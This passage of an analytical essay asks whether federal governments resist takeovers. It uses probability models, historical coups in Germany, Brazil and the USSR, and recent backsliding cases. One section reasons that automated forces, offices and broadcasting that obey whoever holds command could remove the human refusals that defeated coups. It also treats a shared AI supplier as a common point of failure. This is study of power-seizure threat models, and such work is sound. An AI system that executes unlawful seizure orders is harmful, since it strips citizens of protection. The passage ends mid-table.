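The calculation changes if one event can topple all the governments. Let *c* be the probability of such an event, *p* the leader's chance of toppling each government independently if it doesn't happen, and *n* the number of governments. The leader succeeds with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*. With *c* at 30% and *p* at 50%, the chance against five governments is about 32%, roughly half the 65% chance against a single government exposed to the same event. Adding more governments cannot bring the leader's chance below 30%.

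This calculation illustrates correlated failure. The common cause could be a party that most governors are loyal to or an AI supplier that they all use. Reducing *c* from 30% to 10% would cut the leader's chance against five governments to about 13%, a far larger reduction than the country could achieve by creating fifty more states.

The leader may not need every government, either. The table shows how the chance of success varies with the number required.

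| What the leader needs | *p* = 30% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only government | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All five, no common cause | 0.2% | 3% | 17% |
| All five, 30% chance of a common cause | 30% | 32% | 42% |
| At least three of five, no common cause | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Any one of five, no common cause | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

If a leader needs to capture only three of five governments, dividing control among the five gives no more protection than a single government when each is as likely to fall as to hold. Dividing control helps if each government is more likely to hold, but makes a takeover easier if each is more likely to fall. The last row applies to anything a leader needs to obtain only once, such as a complete copy of a dangerous AI model. Giving every government a copy makes the country less safe.

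The number of states a president would need depends on the power sought. A president would need nearly every state to run the whole country's schools, but three might have been enough to change the result of the 2020 election. If Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had awarded their electoral votes to Trump, the two candidates would have tied at 269. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation, and Republicans controlled most of the delegations.

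Governments can also watch one another, which the calculation ignores by treating them as if they all faced the leader at once. Suppose the first of five has a 50% chance of falling, and its fall frightens the others so that each then has an 80% chance of falling. The leader's chance of taking all five rises from 3% to about 20%. If the first fall instead warns the others and they prepare, so that each has a 30% chance of falling, the leader's chance drops to about 0.4%. Whether the first defeat frightens or alerts the other governments may therefore matter more than how many there are.

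### Keeping separate governments able to act together

Having more governments makes it harder to capture them all, but also harder for them to unite against a takeover. Resistance benefits every state, including those that take no part, so each has a reason to let the others take the risk. In a 1997 draft of *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast study this kind of free-riding when states have to pay for shared goods such as defence.

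In their basic game, each state contributes 1 unit, which produces *θ* units of benefit shared equally among all the states. If any state shirks, the others stop contributing for good. Each state values a benefit in the next period at *δ* times its value now. When *δθ* is less than 1, cooperation can last only if there are no more than *θ*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *δθ*) states. When *δθ* is 1 or more, there is no limit. If *θ* is 1.5 and *δ* is 0.6, up to six states can cooperate. If *δ* falls to 0.5, the limit is three. Resisting a president isn't quite the same as paying for defence, but the result suggests that governors who think only about the next few months will struggle to hold a large coalition together.

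The usual remedy for shirking is a central government that can punish states that don't contribute, but that government can then turn on the states. De Figueiredo and Weingast call shirking by the states and abuse by the centre the two dilemmas of federalism, and strengthening the centre to solve the first makes the second worse. Their model also predicts that the centre will take more from states that would find it costly to leave, and will treat some states worse than others. Unequal treatment makes joint resistance harder, because the states that are doing well have less reason to help.

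In *The Robust Federation* (2009), the political scientist Jenna Bednar argues that a federation shouldn't rely on any one safeguard. Courts, elections, political parties and the states' own role in national government can all restrain the centre, but each has weaknesses. A court can rule on a small overreach but may be unable to stop a determined president. Voters can remove a president but rarely do so over a minor dispute about jurisdiction. A robust federation combines safeguards so that one can act when another fails. Its members mostly keep to the rules, and the system can adapt to new circumstances and recover from mistakes. Safeguards can fail together here too, since courts and elections are much less useful as backups for each other if the same people control both.

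*Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), a summary of work by James Gardner, says that lower governments need constitutionally protected powers, locally elected leaders, and courts willing to defend both. They also need their own revenue to use this independence. A province that depends on discretionary grants from the capital is poorly placed to refuse the capital's demands, even if the constitution protects its powers, and may end up carrying out the national leader's policies.

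## Coups and forced takeovers in federations, 1920 to 1991

Germany, Brazil and the Soviet Union were all federations, at least on paper, when someone tried to take them over by force. The attempts failed in Germany in 1920, Brazil in 1961 and the Soviet Union in 1991. They succeeded in Germany in 1932, when the national government seized the state of Prussia, and in Brazil in 1964. State governments played a visible part each time, though they did not always defend the constitution. The cases are famous partly because of the states' involvement, so three failures out of five does not show how often federations survive such attempts. The cases are more useful for working out whose refusal to cooperate mattered, and whether it came from a lower level of government.

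### The Kapp Putsch, March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men, so the government had to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units of mostly former soldiers, which it had been using against communist risings. One of them, the Ehrhardt Brigade, had about 5,000 men in a camp near Berlin. The defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the brigade to disband, but General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around the capital, sent it into Berlin. It arrived early on 13 March 1920, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

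Noske had asked the army's senior commanders during the night to defend the government. Nearly all refused, saying that German soldiers don't fire on German soldiers. President Friedrich Ebert and most of the cabinet left for Dresden, and a call for a general strike went out in the names of the Social Democratic ministers.

Brecht (1966), in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*, describes that morning from inside the Chancellery, where he was an official. He passed the strike call to the press. Then he collected the building's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat, because he remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without one. One of Kapp's men asked whether he would work for the new chancellor. Brecht answered that he had sworn an oath to the constitution and knew of only one chancellor, the old one, and he walked out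 with the stamps. (He had telephoned his brother to ask what he should do. The brother didn't know, but said that he himself was going to fill the bathtub, since strikes cut off the water.)

In Dresden the ministers found that the regional army commander, General Märcker, would neither work with Kapp nor fully back Ebert. They took a night train to Stuttgart, the capital of Württemberg. The heads of the state government met them at the station and gave them a palace for cabinet meetings, and the local garrison stayed loyal. The National Assembly, the elected parliament, met there on 18 March.

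Württemberg's state government did shelter the national government to some extent, but Stuttgart was safer than Dresden because of the attitude of the local troops, who belonged to the national army. Dresden was the capital of Saxony, which also had a friendly state government, led by Social Democrats. The states had lost their own armies under the constitution of 1919, so Württemberg could offer a building, a working administration and a place from which the lawful government could be seen to carry on, but no troops of its own to protect them.

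Kapp held the ministries but could do very little with them. According to Schneider (2021), in *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920*, 12 million people joined the strike. Trains, post, telephone service and newspapers stopped. The central bank refused to pay the rebel soldiers, and national and Prussian officials refused to follow Kapp's orders. Kapp offered the unions a share in his government, and when they declined he threatened strike leaders with summary execution. On 17 March he gave up.

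Brecht credits the putsch's failure equally to the shallowness of the venture, the resistance of the working class, and the loyalty of most top officials in the national and state ministries. Schneider puts the strike first. Each had some reason to see it that way, since Brecht was one of the loyal officials and Schneider is a historian of the labour movement writing for a foundation named after Ebert. The account at GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, credits the officials, the strikers and the central bank. Brecht's picture of the officials is probably too flattering. Many senior men had made their careers under the emperor, and some sympathised with Kapp and waited to see who would win. Schneider notes that significant numbers of officials in the east abandoned the elected government.

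The timing suggests that both kinds of refusal mattered. The strike didn't reach the whole country until Monday, so over the first weekend Kapp's main problem was that officials refused to issue orders and payments for him. After Monday the strike would probably have been enough to defeat him by itself. The states mattered less. If Stuttgart had turned the ministers away, Kapp's supporters might have caught them, but the strike call had already gone out from Berlin.

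Some local governments acted on their own. Before a Freikorps unit arrived in Harburg, near Hamburg, town officials quietly arrested the commander of the local army battalion, which left his soldiers without a leader.

In Bavaria, by contrast, the army commander and conservative politicians, including Gustav von Kahr, demanded that the Social Democratic state government set up an emergency regime. The government resigned instead, and the state parliament elected Kahr as premier. Hermann Ehrhardt's brigade had occupied Berlin and driven the national government to take refuge in another state. Within a few weeks, Ehrhardt fled to Munich, where he could be confident that nobody would prosecute him.

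### Prussia, 1932, and the end of the German states

Prussia's new Social Democratic leaders, Otto Braun and Carl Severing, drew the opposite lesson to Bavaria's leaders. They removed three provincial governors, three district presidents and 88 county administrators who had been willing to follow Kapp, going much further than the national government did. Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's people, and its police force of roughly 90,000 was nearly as large as the army. For most of the next twelve years, Prussia was the strongest obstacle to an authoritarian government in Berlin.

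By the summer of 1932, Prussia's government was weak. In the state election that April, the Nazis and the Communists together won more than half the seats. They would never have governed together, but they could stop anyone else from forming a majority, so Braun's cabinet stayed on as a caretaker. Shortly before the election, the old parliament had also made it harder to elect a new premier, which gave Braun's opponents an easy grievance.

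Article 48 of Germany's constitution let the president compel a state to carry out its legal duties, with troops if necessary. It also let him take whatever measures were needed to restore public order if it was in serious danger. Democrats were the first to use the article against an elected state government. In 1923, under President Ebert, the national government removed the government of Saxony, which included Communists.

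On 17 July 1932 a Nazi march through Altona, then a Prussian town, led to street fighting in which 18 people died. The chancellor, Franz von Papen, had little support in parliament and governed through decrees signed by President Paul von Hindenburg. He claimed that Prussia could no longer keep order, although his own government had lifted the ban on the Nazi stormtroopers a month earlier. On 20 July he produced one decree that made him commissioner for Prussia, with power to remove its ministers, and another that put Berlin and the surrounding province under military control.

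Severing, the Prussian interior minister, said he would yield only to force. That evening a handful of police officers arrived with his replacement, and he left his office. Nobody fired a shot during the takeover, though soldiers arrested the heads of the Berlin police and held them until they promised to stay away from their posts.

Severing had several reasons not to fight. He doubted that his police could beat the army, or that all of them would try. A national election was eleven days away, and a battle in Berlin would have given Papen an excuse to cancel it. Another general strike looked hopeless with more than five million people registered as unemployed. Schneider explains the unions' failure to strike in 1933 by mass unemployment, the split between Social Democrats and Communists, years of union decline and a feeling that the enemy was already too strong. Nearly all of these conditions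 were already present in July 1932.

Brecht adds a legal reason, which may be the most important one for the claim about lower governments. In 1920 the rebels were attacking the constitutional president, whereas in 1932 and 1933 the constitutional president himself appointed the new rulers. Most ministry officials sided with the president both times, which left Kapp helpless but made Papen's task easy.

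Prussia went to court, and Brecht argued its case. Bavaria and Baden joined in, since Papen could do the same to them. In October the constitutional court in Leipzig found that Prussia had not neglected its duties and that its ministers still represented it in the national chamber of the states. Braun's cabinet recovered its title, but the court let Papen's commissioners keep running the administration, including the police. The three months of legal argument helped the national government because it already held what it wanted, whereas delay usually helps the people resisting a takeover.

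Hitler did not have to win control of Prussia when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. His colleague Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry, which controlled the country's largest police force. In February, Göring enrolled about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from Nazi organisations.

The other states fell within days of one another. A decree issued on 28 February, after a fire at the parliament building, allowed the national government to take over any state that failed to maintain order. After the national election of 5 March, local Nazis in Hamburg, Württemberg, Baden, Saxony and several other states occupied public buildings and demanded control of the police. The national interior minister cited the disorder as grounds for sending in commissioners. Bavaria's premier, Heinrich Held, protested and asked the army for help, but it did not intervene, and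 a commissioner took power in Munich on 9 March.

Three laws then made the change permanent:

- The law of 31 March 1933 dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's and refilled them according to the results of the national election.
- The law of 7 April created national governors who could appoint and dismiss state governments.
- The law of 30 January 1934 abolished the state parliaments, transferred the states' sovereign powers to the national government and placed their governments under its orders.

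One presidential power could reach all seventeen German states, and the same party was strong in all of them, so their failures were correlated and a takeover did not require seventeen separate fights. Prussia, the largest state, fell in 1932, before Hitler took office, and the only help other states gave it was a lawsuit. Prussia's size made things worse because its police force could have been the republic's main defence. Papen took control of that force in one afternoon and later handed it to Hitler.

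Prussia probably could not have won a fight in July 1932. Some historians think that even a losing battle would have been better than none, because it would have shown supporters of the republic that somebody was prepared to defend it, though nobody can settle this now.

### Brazil, 1961

On 25 August 1961 Brazil's president, Jânio Quadros, unexpectedly resigned. Under the constitution, his successor was the vice president, João Goulart. Goulart was on his way back from an official visit to China, and the army, navy and air force ministers announced that they would not let him take office. They regarded him as a danger to national security because of his ties to the left.

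Leonel Brizola, the governor of Rio Grande do Sul in the far south, was Goulart's brother-in-law and belonged to the same party. He fortified the governor's palace in Porto Alegre with the state's military police, a force with army-style training that answered to him. National authorities had silenced several local radio stations for carrying his statements. Brizola took over Rádio Guaíba, which was still on the air, moved its studio into the palace basement and put state police around the transmitter. About a hundred other stations eventually relayed the broadcasts, and large crowds gathered outside the palace. His effort became known as the Legality Campaign.

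The minister of war ordered the Third Army, the national force based in the south, to suppress Brizola. An air attack on the palace was also being prepared, but non-commissioned officers at the nearby Canoas air base kept the aircraft on the ground. On 28 August the Third Army's commander, General José Machado Lopes, went to the palace and told Brizola that he would support the constitutional succession. Brizola's supporters had feared that he was coming to arrest the governor.

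The military ministers then faced a civil war against one of their own armies, and settled. Congress changed the constitution on 2 September to give a prime minister most of the executive power, and Goulart took office as a weakened president on 7 September. Brizola considered this a surrender. Voters restored the president's full powers in a referendum in January 1963.

Machado Lopes's decision was decisive, because the state police could not have held out for long against the Third Army. He may have been inclined to refuse his minister's order anyway, but Brizola made refusal look much safer. Without Brizola, there would have been no organised opposition to the order. Brizola was an elected governor with armed police, a crowd in the square and a radio network telling Machado Lopes's own soldiers that the order was illegal.

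Other governors took different sides. Mauro Borges of Goiás supported Goulart's succession. Carlos Lacerda, whose state contained the city of Rio de Janeiro, supported the ministers and used his police against Goulart's sympathisers. Brizola had strong family and party reasons to defend the law, and state police to do it with, roughly Madison's combination of motive and means.

### Brazil, 1964

Less than three years later, governors helped overthrow the same president. By then Goulart was promising land reform and nationalisation, inflation was high, and his lenient treatment of mutinous sailors had alarmed many officers. His opponents said he was preparing a coup of his own. Their one piece of evidence was that in October 1963, during a quarrel with Lacerda, he had asked Congress for nationwide emergency powers, which many people expected him to use against hostile governors. The governors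 remembered the request even though he withdrew it within days.

The revolt began on 31 March 1964 in the inland state of Minas Gerais. General Olímpio Mourão Filho set out for Rio with about 2,700 soldiers, and the state's military police joined the operation. The governor, José de Magalhães Pinto, had prepared for a longer war. He brought nationally known politicians into his state cabinet, including one to seek recognition abroad, and arranged port access with neighbouring Espírito Santo. The governors of São Paulo, Paraná, Alagoas and Rio's state also supported the coup, as did the United States. Only the governors of Pernambuco and Sergipe are usually counted on Goulart's side, and the military removed both.

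On the road from Minas the government had more troops than the rebels, around 5,000, but many of them changed sides when the forces met. The army commander in São Paulo, previously an ally of Goulart, joined the revolt that night.

Goulart flew to Porto Alegre, where Brizola, no longer governor, was trying to repeat his resistance of 1961. The crowds came out again, and the new commander of the Third Army was loyal. But voters had since elected a different governor, Ildo Meneghetti, who was part of the conspiracy. When the loyal general tried to take command of the state's military police, Meneghetti refused to hand it over and moved his government to a police barracks in Passo Fundo. Most of the army garrisons in the south also turned against Goulart. He decided not to fight and went into exile in Uruguay. Congress had already declared the presidency vacant, which the constitution did not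 allow while he was still in the country.

Rio Grande do Sul helped to protect the lawful president, Goulart, in 1961 and helped to remove him in 1964, with the same police, palace and army headquarters both times. The state had a different governor by 1964, but Goulart had also lost a good deal of middle-class and military support, and the plotters had spent far longer preparing. Still, the comparison shows that a separate chain of command guarantees little, because it lets a governor resist the national government whether that government is breaking the law or trying to uphold it.

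Hamilton imagined states warning one another about a usurper and combining their forces against him. Brazil's governors did almost exactly this in 1964 against President Goulart, who they believed, or said they believed, was a usurper. The result was 21 years of military rule.

The new regime knew that the governors had helped it take power, and it made sure they could not help overthrow another government. It ended direct elections for governor and in 1967 placed the state police forces under army supervision. It removed São Paulo's governor in 1966 and stripped Lacerda of his political rights in 1968, although both had supported the coup. Borges, who had defended the succession in 1961 and then gone along with the coup, lost his post in November 1964.

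### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet constitution described a federation whose republics could secede, but for most of the country's history the Communist Party chose the leaders of every republic. This changed in 1990 and 1991, when several republics held competitive elections. Russia, the largest, had almost 150 million people, about 51% of the Soviet population. In June 1991 Boris Yeltsin was elected its president with 57% of the vote. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, had never faced a popular election for his post.

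Gorbachev and the leaders of several republics were due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would have moved much of the union's power to the republics. On 18 August a group of senior officials detained him at his holiday home in Crimea. The eight members of their emergency committee included the vice president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They said they were saving the country from disintegration and chaos. On 19 August they sent tanks into Moscow.

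The committee formally controlled every armed organisation in the country, while Yeltsin had very few forces of his own. But the committee failed to arrest him at his country house that morning, although KGB troops were nearby. He reached the parliament building, known as the White House, climbed onto a tank outside and read a statement calling the committee illegal. He then issued decrees telling officials and soldiers in Russia to obey him until Gorbachev returned.

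This gave every officer in Moscow two sets of orders to choose from. Some tank crews switched sides and guarded the White House. The committee planned to storm it on the night of 20 August, but officers in the KGB's Alpha Group, which would have led the assault, were unwilling to go ahead, and several army commanders stalled. Tens of thousands of people stood around the building, and an attack would have killed many of them. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The next morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed.

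The committee also failed to control the news. Television mostly showed ballet and official announcements, but the main evening programme on 19 August included a report showing Yeltsin on the tank. The committee's press conference did it more harm, because viewers could see its nominal leader's hands shaking. The telephones in the White House kept working. In Leningrad the elected mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, appeared on local television and persuaded the regional commander to keep his troops outside the city.

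Yeltsin called for a general strike, but the response was patchy. The leaders of the other republics were divided. Lithuania, Latvia and Moldova opposed the coup, the leaders of Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan and Belarus leaned towards the committee, and Ukraine's leader mostly waited. Yeltsin's advantage was that his rival government was in the same city as the plotters and had a better claim to speak for the public.

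Gorbachev came back to Moscow with much less power than Yeltsin. Yeltsin suspended the Communist Party in Russia, and Ukraine declared independence on 24 August. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to end the union, which formally dissolved on 26 December. The lower governments had defeated the coup and then abolished the country that the plotters wanted to preserve. For people in Lithuania this was liberation, but it is a less reassuring example of how to protect a national democracy, because the country did not survive. Yeltsin did not reliably obey the law either. In 1993, as president of an independent Russia, he dissolved its parliament in breach of the constitution and had tanks shell the White House, where he had resisted the coup.

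### Strikes, soldiers and states

Strikes can explain only the first of these outcomes. In 1932 the Communists called for a general strike, but the Social Democrats and the unions did not, and workers did not follow the call. Strikes played a secondary role in 1961 and 1991. In 1964 a strike by Goulart's own supporters in Rio stopped public transport, which made it harder for them to gather.

The army's behaviour fits the outcomes much better. In 1961 and 1991 large parts of it refused to act for the plotters, whereas in 1932 and 1964 nearly all of it ended up on the winning side. Even in 1920, most regional commanders avoided committing themselves to Kapp. But this explanation is partly circular. If Singh is right that soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win, a divided army is both a sign and a cause of an uncertain outcome.

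Lower governments therefore had a more modest role than the strongest version of the claim gives them. No state defeated a united national army in any of the five cases. Brizola and Yeltsin gave national soldiers a lawful alternative to their orders, and did so early, in public and from a defended building. Severing had far more armed men than either of them but did not try this. Württemberg contributed less than Brizola and Yeltsin did, but it kept a lawful government visible for the few days the strikers needed.

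### What automation might have changed

Brizola and Yeltsin succeeded by persuading people who were supposed to obey someone else. A broadcast or a crowd can't win over an automated force unless its designers have given it a way to recognise an illegal order.

A machine army that obeyed orders would not always have helped the plotters. In 1920 and 1964, soldiers refused to defend the lawful government. A machine army that obeyed Noske might have stopped the Ehrhardt Brigade at the edge of Berlin. But in 1961 and 1991, the ministers who lawfully commanded the forces were breaking the constitution themselves. Reliable obedience to the top of the national chain of command therefore protects against rebellion by subordinates but makes it easier for those at the top to seize power.

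Training AI systems to follow the law would have worked well against Kapp, who had no legal case. It might have failed in 1932, because Papen had a presidential decree and the court took three months to find fault with it. Law-abiding AI systems would probably have obeyed the decree, as law-abiding officials did.

The table below is inference rather than historical record. It assumes that machines carry out orders from whoever holds the relevant command or password, without evaluating them.

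| Episode | Human refusals that mattered | Automated forces | Automated offices and services | Automated broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920 | Officials, bank staff and strikers refused to serve Kapp. Army commanders refused to defend the government. | Could have saved the government if they obeyed Noske, or helped Kapp if Lüttwitz controlled them | Would have removed most of the refusals, unless someone like Brecht took the passwords as he took the stamps | Would have let Kapp address the country during the strike |
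| Prussia, 1932 | Almost none. Ministers, police and unions gave way. | Little change, unless Prussia had machines that only its own ministers could command | Little change, since officials already obeyed | Little change |
| Brazil, 1961 | Airmen kept the bombers grounded. The Third Army's commander rejected his orders. | Would probably have removed both refusals, since the military ministers gave the orders | Little change | Would have silenced Brizola if the capital could switch off his transmitter |
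| Brazil, 1964 | Soldiers refused to fight for Goulart. Governors withheld their police. | Could have saved Goulart, had he been willing to use them | Little change | Little change, since Brizola's broadcasts failed anyway |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Alpha Group officers, tank crews and army commanders would not attack the White House. | Would probably have removed the refusals, since the plotters ran the army and the KGB | Could have cut the White House telephones and located Yeltsin sooner | Would probably have kept Yeltsin off the evening news |

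## Elected leaders against lower governments since 1999

An elected leader who wants to escape legal limits can usually overcome a governor's opposition without sending troops. The leader can withhold money from the state, have a national prosecutor charge the governor with corruption, or wait for the ruling party to win the state. These methods take years and many are lawful, so officials seldom receive an order as plainly illegal as the ones Soviet officers refused in August 1991.

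### How often federations backslide

In *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, Kaufman and colleagues compared federal and unitary democracies between 1974 and 2021. They used scores from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate each country's political institutions. A country counted as a democracy if it had scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for eight consecutive years on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which covers several features of democracy, including fair elections and a free press. That gave them 105 countries, 18 of them federations.

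Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak used V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which also rates the courts and other limits on the executive, to identify backsliding. A country's score had to drop so far below its earlier peak that the margins of error no longer overlapped, and 52 countries met this test. According to their *Appendix*, they then removed countries whose decline did not also appear in at least two other datasets, along with cases that a coup explained. This left 21 countries.

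| | Federal | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 18 | 87 |
| Backsliders | 4 (22%) | 17 (20%) |
| Backsliders that became autocracies | 2 (50%) | 9 (53%) |
| Average fall in liberal democracy score | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Average fall per year | 0.031 | 0.020 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The federations fell further and faster on average, but Venezuela accounts for most of the difference in how far they fell. Without it, the federations' average fall is 0.20.

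The figures show that a federal constitution doesn't always prevent backsliding, but 18 federations are too few to rule out that it gives useful protection. With 17 unitary backsliders, the gap would have passed the usual test of significance only if no federation had backslid. If we treat the 18 as a random sample, the true rate for federations could be from about 6% to 48%, so their risk might be a third of the unitary rate or more than double it. For the share of backsliding federations that became autocracies, the range is 7% to 93%, which is too wide to be of much use.

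Federations also differ from other countries in that many are large and have deep regional or ethnic divisions, which may themselves put democracy at risk. The comparison doesn't adjust for this, so federalism could be offsetting that risk without the averages showing it.

Kaufman and colleagues also tested whether backsliding was related to the authority regions actually have, whatever the constitution calls them. Most of these tests found no relationship. In one test, reported in the appendix, more regional self-rule went with more backsliding among the final 21 backsliders. That test controlled only for whether a country was federal or unitary, and the researchers describe the exercise as exploratory. The result doesn't suggest that self-rule helps, and it is only weak evidence of harm, because with so few backsliders a handful of countries could produce it.

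### Two conditions

Kaufman and colleagues expected to find no average effect, because they think federalism protects democracy only when two conditions are both met. First, the states must have their own money and control functions that a would-be autocrat needs, such as courts, police, elections and public services. Second, opposition parties, or members of the leader's party willing to defy the leader, must govern enough states. They don't give a number for "enough", because it depends on each country's rules for elections and lawmaking.

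They examined the four federations that had backslid and concluded that both conditions largely held in the United States and Brazil, which remained democracies, and failed in Venezuela and India.

### The United States in 2020

In November 2020, Republicans held the governorship and the legislature in 22 states, which together had 219 of the 270 electoral votes needed to win. Even if all of those states had been willing to fix the result for Donald Trump, he would have needed 51 more votes from states where Democrats held at least part of the government.

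Joe Biden won two of the 22, Arizona and Georgia. Trump called Georgia's secretary of state, the Republican Brad Raffensperger, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin. Raffensperger refused. Trump has said he was trying to uncover fraud and did nothing wrong.

The opposition's control of other states probably mattered as much as the famous refusals by Republicans such as Raffensperger. Trump could not have changed the outcome with Arizona and Georgia alone. He also needed a state such as Wisconsin, Michigan or Pennsylvania, all of which had Democratic governors.

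Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits over the 2020 election and lost 61, most of them in state courts. Kaufman and colleagues cite a count in which judges with known Republican ties cast about half the votes in these cases and rejected Trump's claims nearly two-thirds of the time. They also suggest that Trump might have captured a more centralised judiciary before the election.

That is possible, but Trump also lost in the federal courts. The Supreme Court, to which he had appointed three of the nine justices, declined to hear his side's attempts to overturn the result. His vice president, Mike Pence, refused to set aside electoral votes when Congress met to count them. The states made Trump's task much harder, but stopping him also required people inside the national government to refuse him.

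The protection was temporary in one sense, because Trump won the 2024 election and returned to office. His second term has brought disputes with states and cities over troop deployments and federal funding, in which his administration says it is restoring order and enforcing federal law. In Gultasli's *Professor Galston*, William Galston of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, argues that federalism "slows" a shift towards competitive authoritarianism, in which opposition parties can still contest elections and sometimes win them, but the ruling side uses the state to tilt the contest. His claim is close to the guarded one that Landau and his co-authors make.

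### Brazil under Bolsonaro

Jair Bolsonaro became president of Brazil in January 2019. Thirteen of the 27 governors (counting the Federal District's) had aligned themselves with him, eight belonged to the opposition, and six had taken no clear side.

Bolsonaro's alliance soon weakened. João Doria, the governor of São Paulo, had campaigned as an ally but became a rival for the presidency. Wilson Witzel of Rio de Janeiro broke with him over the Covid-19 pandemic. Bolsonaro argued that restrictions would do more harm than the disease, but most governors imposed them anyway.

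The state military police, the kind of force that Leonel Brizola had used in 1961, still answered to governors. Many officers supported Bolsonaro, and some joined his rallies although the law forbade it. In 2021, 25 governors signed a statement promising to keep the police within the constitution. Few police took part in the protests after Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 election.

A week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva succeeded Bolsonaro as president, a crowd of Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília. A Supreme Court justice suspended the Federal District's governor for 90 days while questions remained about his role in the attack. All the governors, including the suspended one, condemned the violence and accepted the election result.

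Brazil fits the first condition less well than the United States does. A national electoral court runs its elections, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that this court and the Supreme Court defended the result most directly, but they argue that federalism helped keep the electoral court independent. The president appoints only two of its seven members, and must choose them from a list drawn up by the Supreme Court. Bolsonaro would have needed a disciplined majority in Congress to change those rules, and Congress had about 30 parties, most with strong local roots. The argument is plausible, but it makes federalism's contribution indirect, and a country without states could protect its electoral court in much the same way.

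Aroney, Costa and Cunha, in *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation* (2026), take a much dimmer view of Brazilian federalism. They think the states work mostly as administrative units of the national government, and they describe the country's roughly 5,500 municipalities as financially dependent. The president also has sweeping emergency powers and an almost unlimited power to intervene in the states. They cite Bolsonaro's pandemic decrees and Lula's response to the Brasília riot as examples of presidents using emergency powers to consolidate their position. (Lula put the Federal District's police under national control, saying that they had failed to stop the attack.)

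The two accounts agree that during the pandemic the Supreme Court upheld the governors' right to impose health restrictions against Bolsonaro's wishes. Aroney and colleagues can't tell whether the court had come to value state autonomy or was resisting one particular president. Either motive protected the governors in 2020, but a court that was only resisting Bolsonaro might not protect them from a president it likes better.

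### Venezuela under Chávez

Hugo Chávez took office in February 1999 promising to replace a discredited two-party system. Voters elected an assembly dominated by his supporters, which wrote a new constitution with a longer presidential term and a single-chamber legislature.

Venezuelans had elected their governors for only ten years, and the states still had few powers and got almost all their revenue from the national government. After oil prices rose in 2003, Chávez spent much of the new money on social programmes and neighbourhood councils that his own government controlled. The courts and the electoral council were national bodies, and his majority in the legislature filled both with allies and expanded the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32.

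Some governors and mayors had their own police, but the National Guard had about 33,000 officers and answered to the president. During the protests of the early 2000s, governors used their police to protect marches by their own side and contain the other side's. The national government did the same with larger forces. In April 2002 a group of military officers detained Chávez for several days. The failed coup gave him grounds to purge the armed forces and organise a militia loyal to the government.

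The appendix's lists of who controlled each state complicate the argument about the second condition. The opposition won 9 of Venezuela's 23 states in 2000, a larger share than the Brazilian opposition held under Bolsonaro. Venezuela had become an autocracy by 2003, by Kaufman and colleagues' measure, and the opposition was not reduced to two governors until the 2004 election. A shortage of opposition governors therefore can't explain the initial fall into autocracy. The weakness of the governors' offices and Chávez's control of the national institutions fit the timing better.

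State office produced rivals to Chávez, as Myerson's model predicts. His main challengers in 1998, 2000, 2006 and 2012 were all current or former governors, and all lost. Chávez was popular for much of this time, especially during the oil boom, and the opposition made mistakes, including boycotting the 2005 legislative election, which left his side in full control of the chamber. But national authorities also influenced who could compete. Before the 2008 local elections, the electoral council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates, citing corruption. Manuel Rosales, the challenger in 2006, fled the country in 2009 after national prosecutors charged him with corruption. He called the charges political persecution.

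### India under Modi

Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) won a parliamentary majority in 2014. It had governed five states in 2013, and by March 2018 it governed 21 of 29, alone or in coalition.

The constitution also gives India's national government unusual power over states. Under Article 356, it can suspend a state's government in exceptional circumstances and govern the state directly, an arrangement known as President's Rule. The power resembles the one Franz von Papen used against Prussia. Modi's government imposed President's Rule on Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand in 2016, citing a breakdown of constitutional government in each. The Supreme Court nullified both attempts, doing far more for the states than the German court did for Prussia in 1932. By 2018 the BJP governed both states anyway, having gained power through party politics.

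In 2019 India's Parliament removed the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, the country's only Muslim-majority state, and split it into two territories under national control. The government said the state's special status had encouraged separatism and held back development. Rekha Oleschak-Pillai, in *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding* (Fiseha, McCulloch and colleagues, 2025), calls the change a wake-up call for the states that the BJP didn't govern. India's constitution lets the national government redraw or demote states without a constitutional amendment that other states would have to approve.

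Several opposition states refused to carry out a new citizenship law and a planned national register of citizens, both of which critics said discriminated against Muslims. The government said the law protected persecuted minorities from neighbouring countries. Kaufman and colleagues accept that opposition states slowed Modi's programme, but find that the states couldn't stop it.

By their measure, India stopped being a democracy in 2019. V-Dem also classes it as an electoral autocracy, but some scholars critical of Modi disagree, and his government rejects such ratings as biased. In 2023 a new law gave the government the deciding vote in choosing the Election Commission, which runs national and state elections. Fiseha and colleagues say this gives the ruling party undue power over future elections. But voters could still limit Modi's power in the 2024 national election, when the BJP lost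 its majority. It had to form a coalition, and some of its partners were regional parties with a stake in their own states' powers.

### What four cases can establish

| | Main powers of the states | States outside the leader's control | Leader's time in office | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017–21 | Elections, courts, police, taxes | 28 of 50 in 2020, including 13 with divided control | One term | Remained a democracy |
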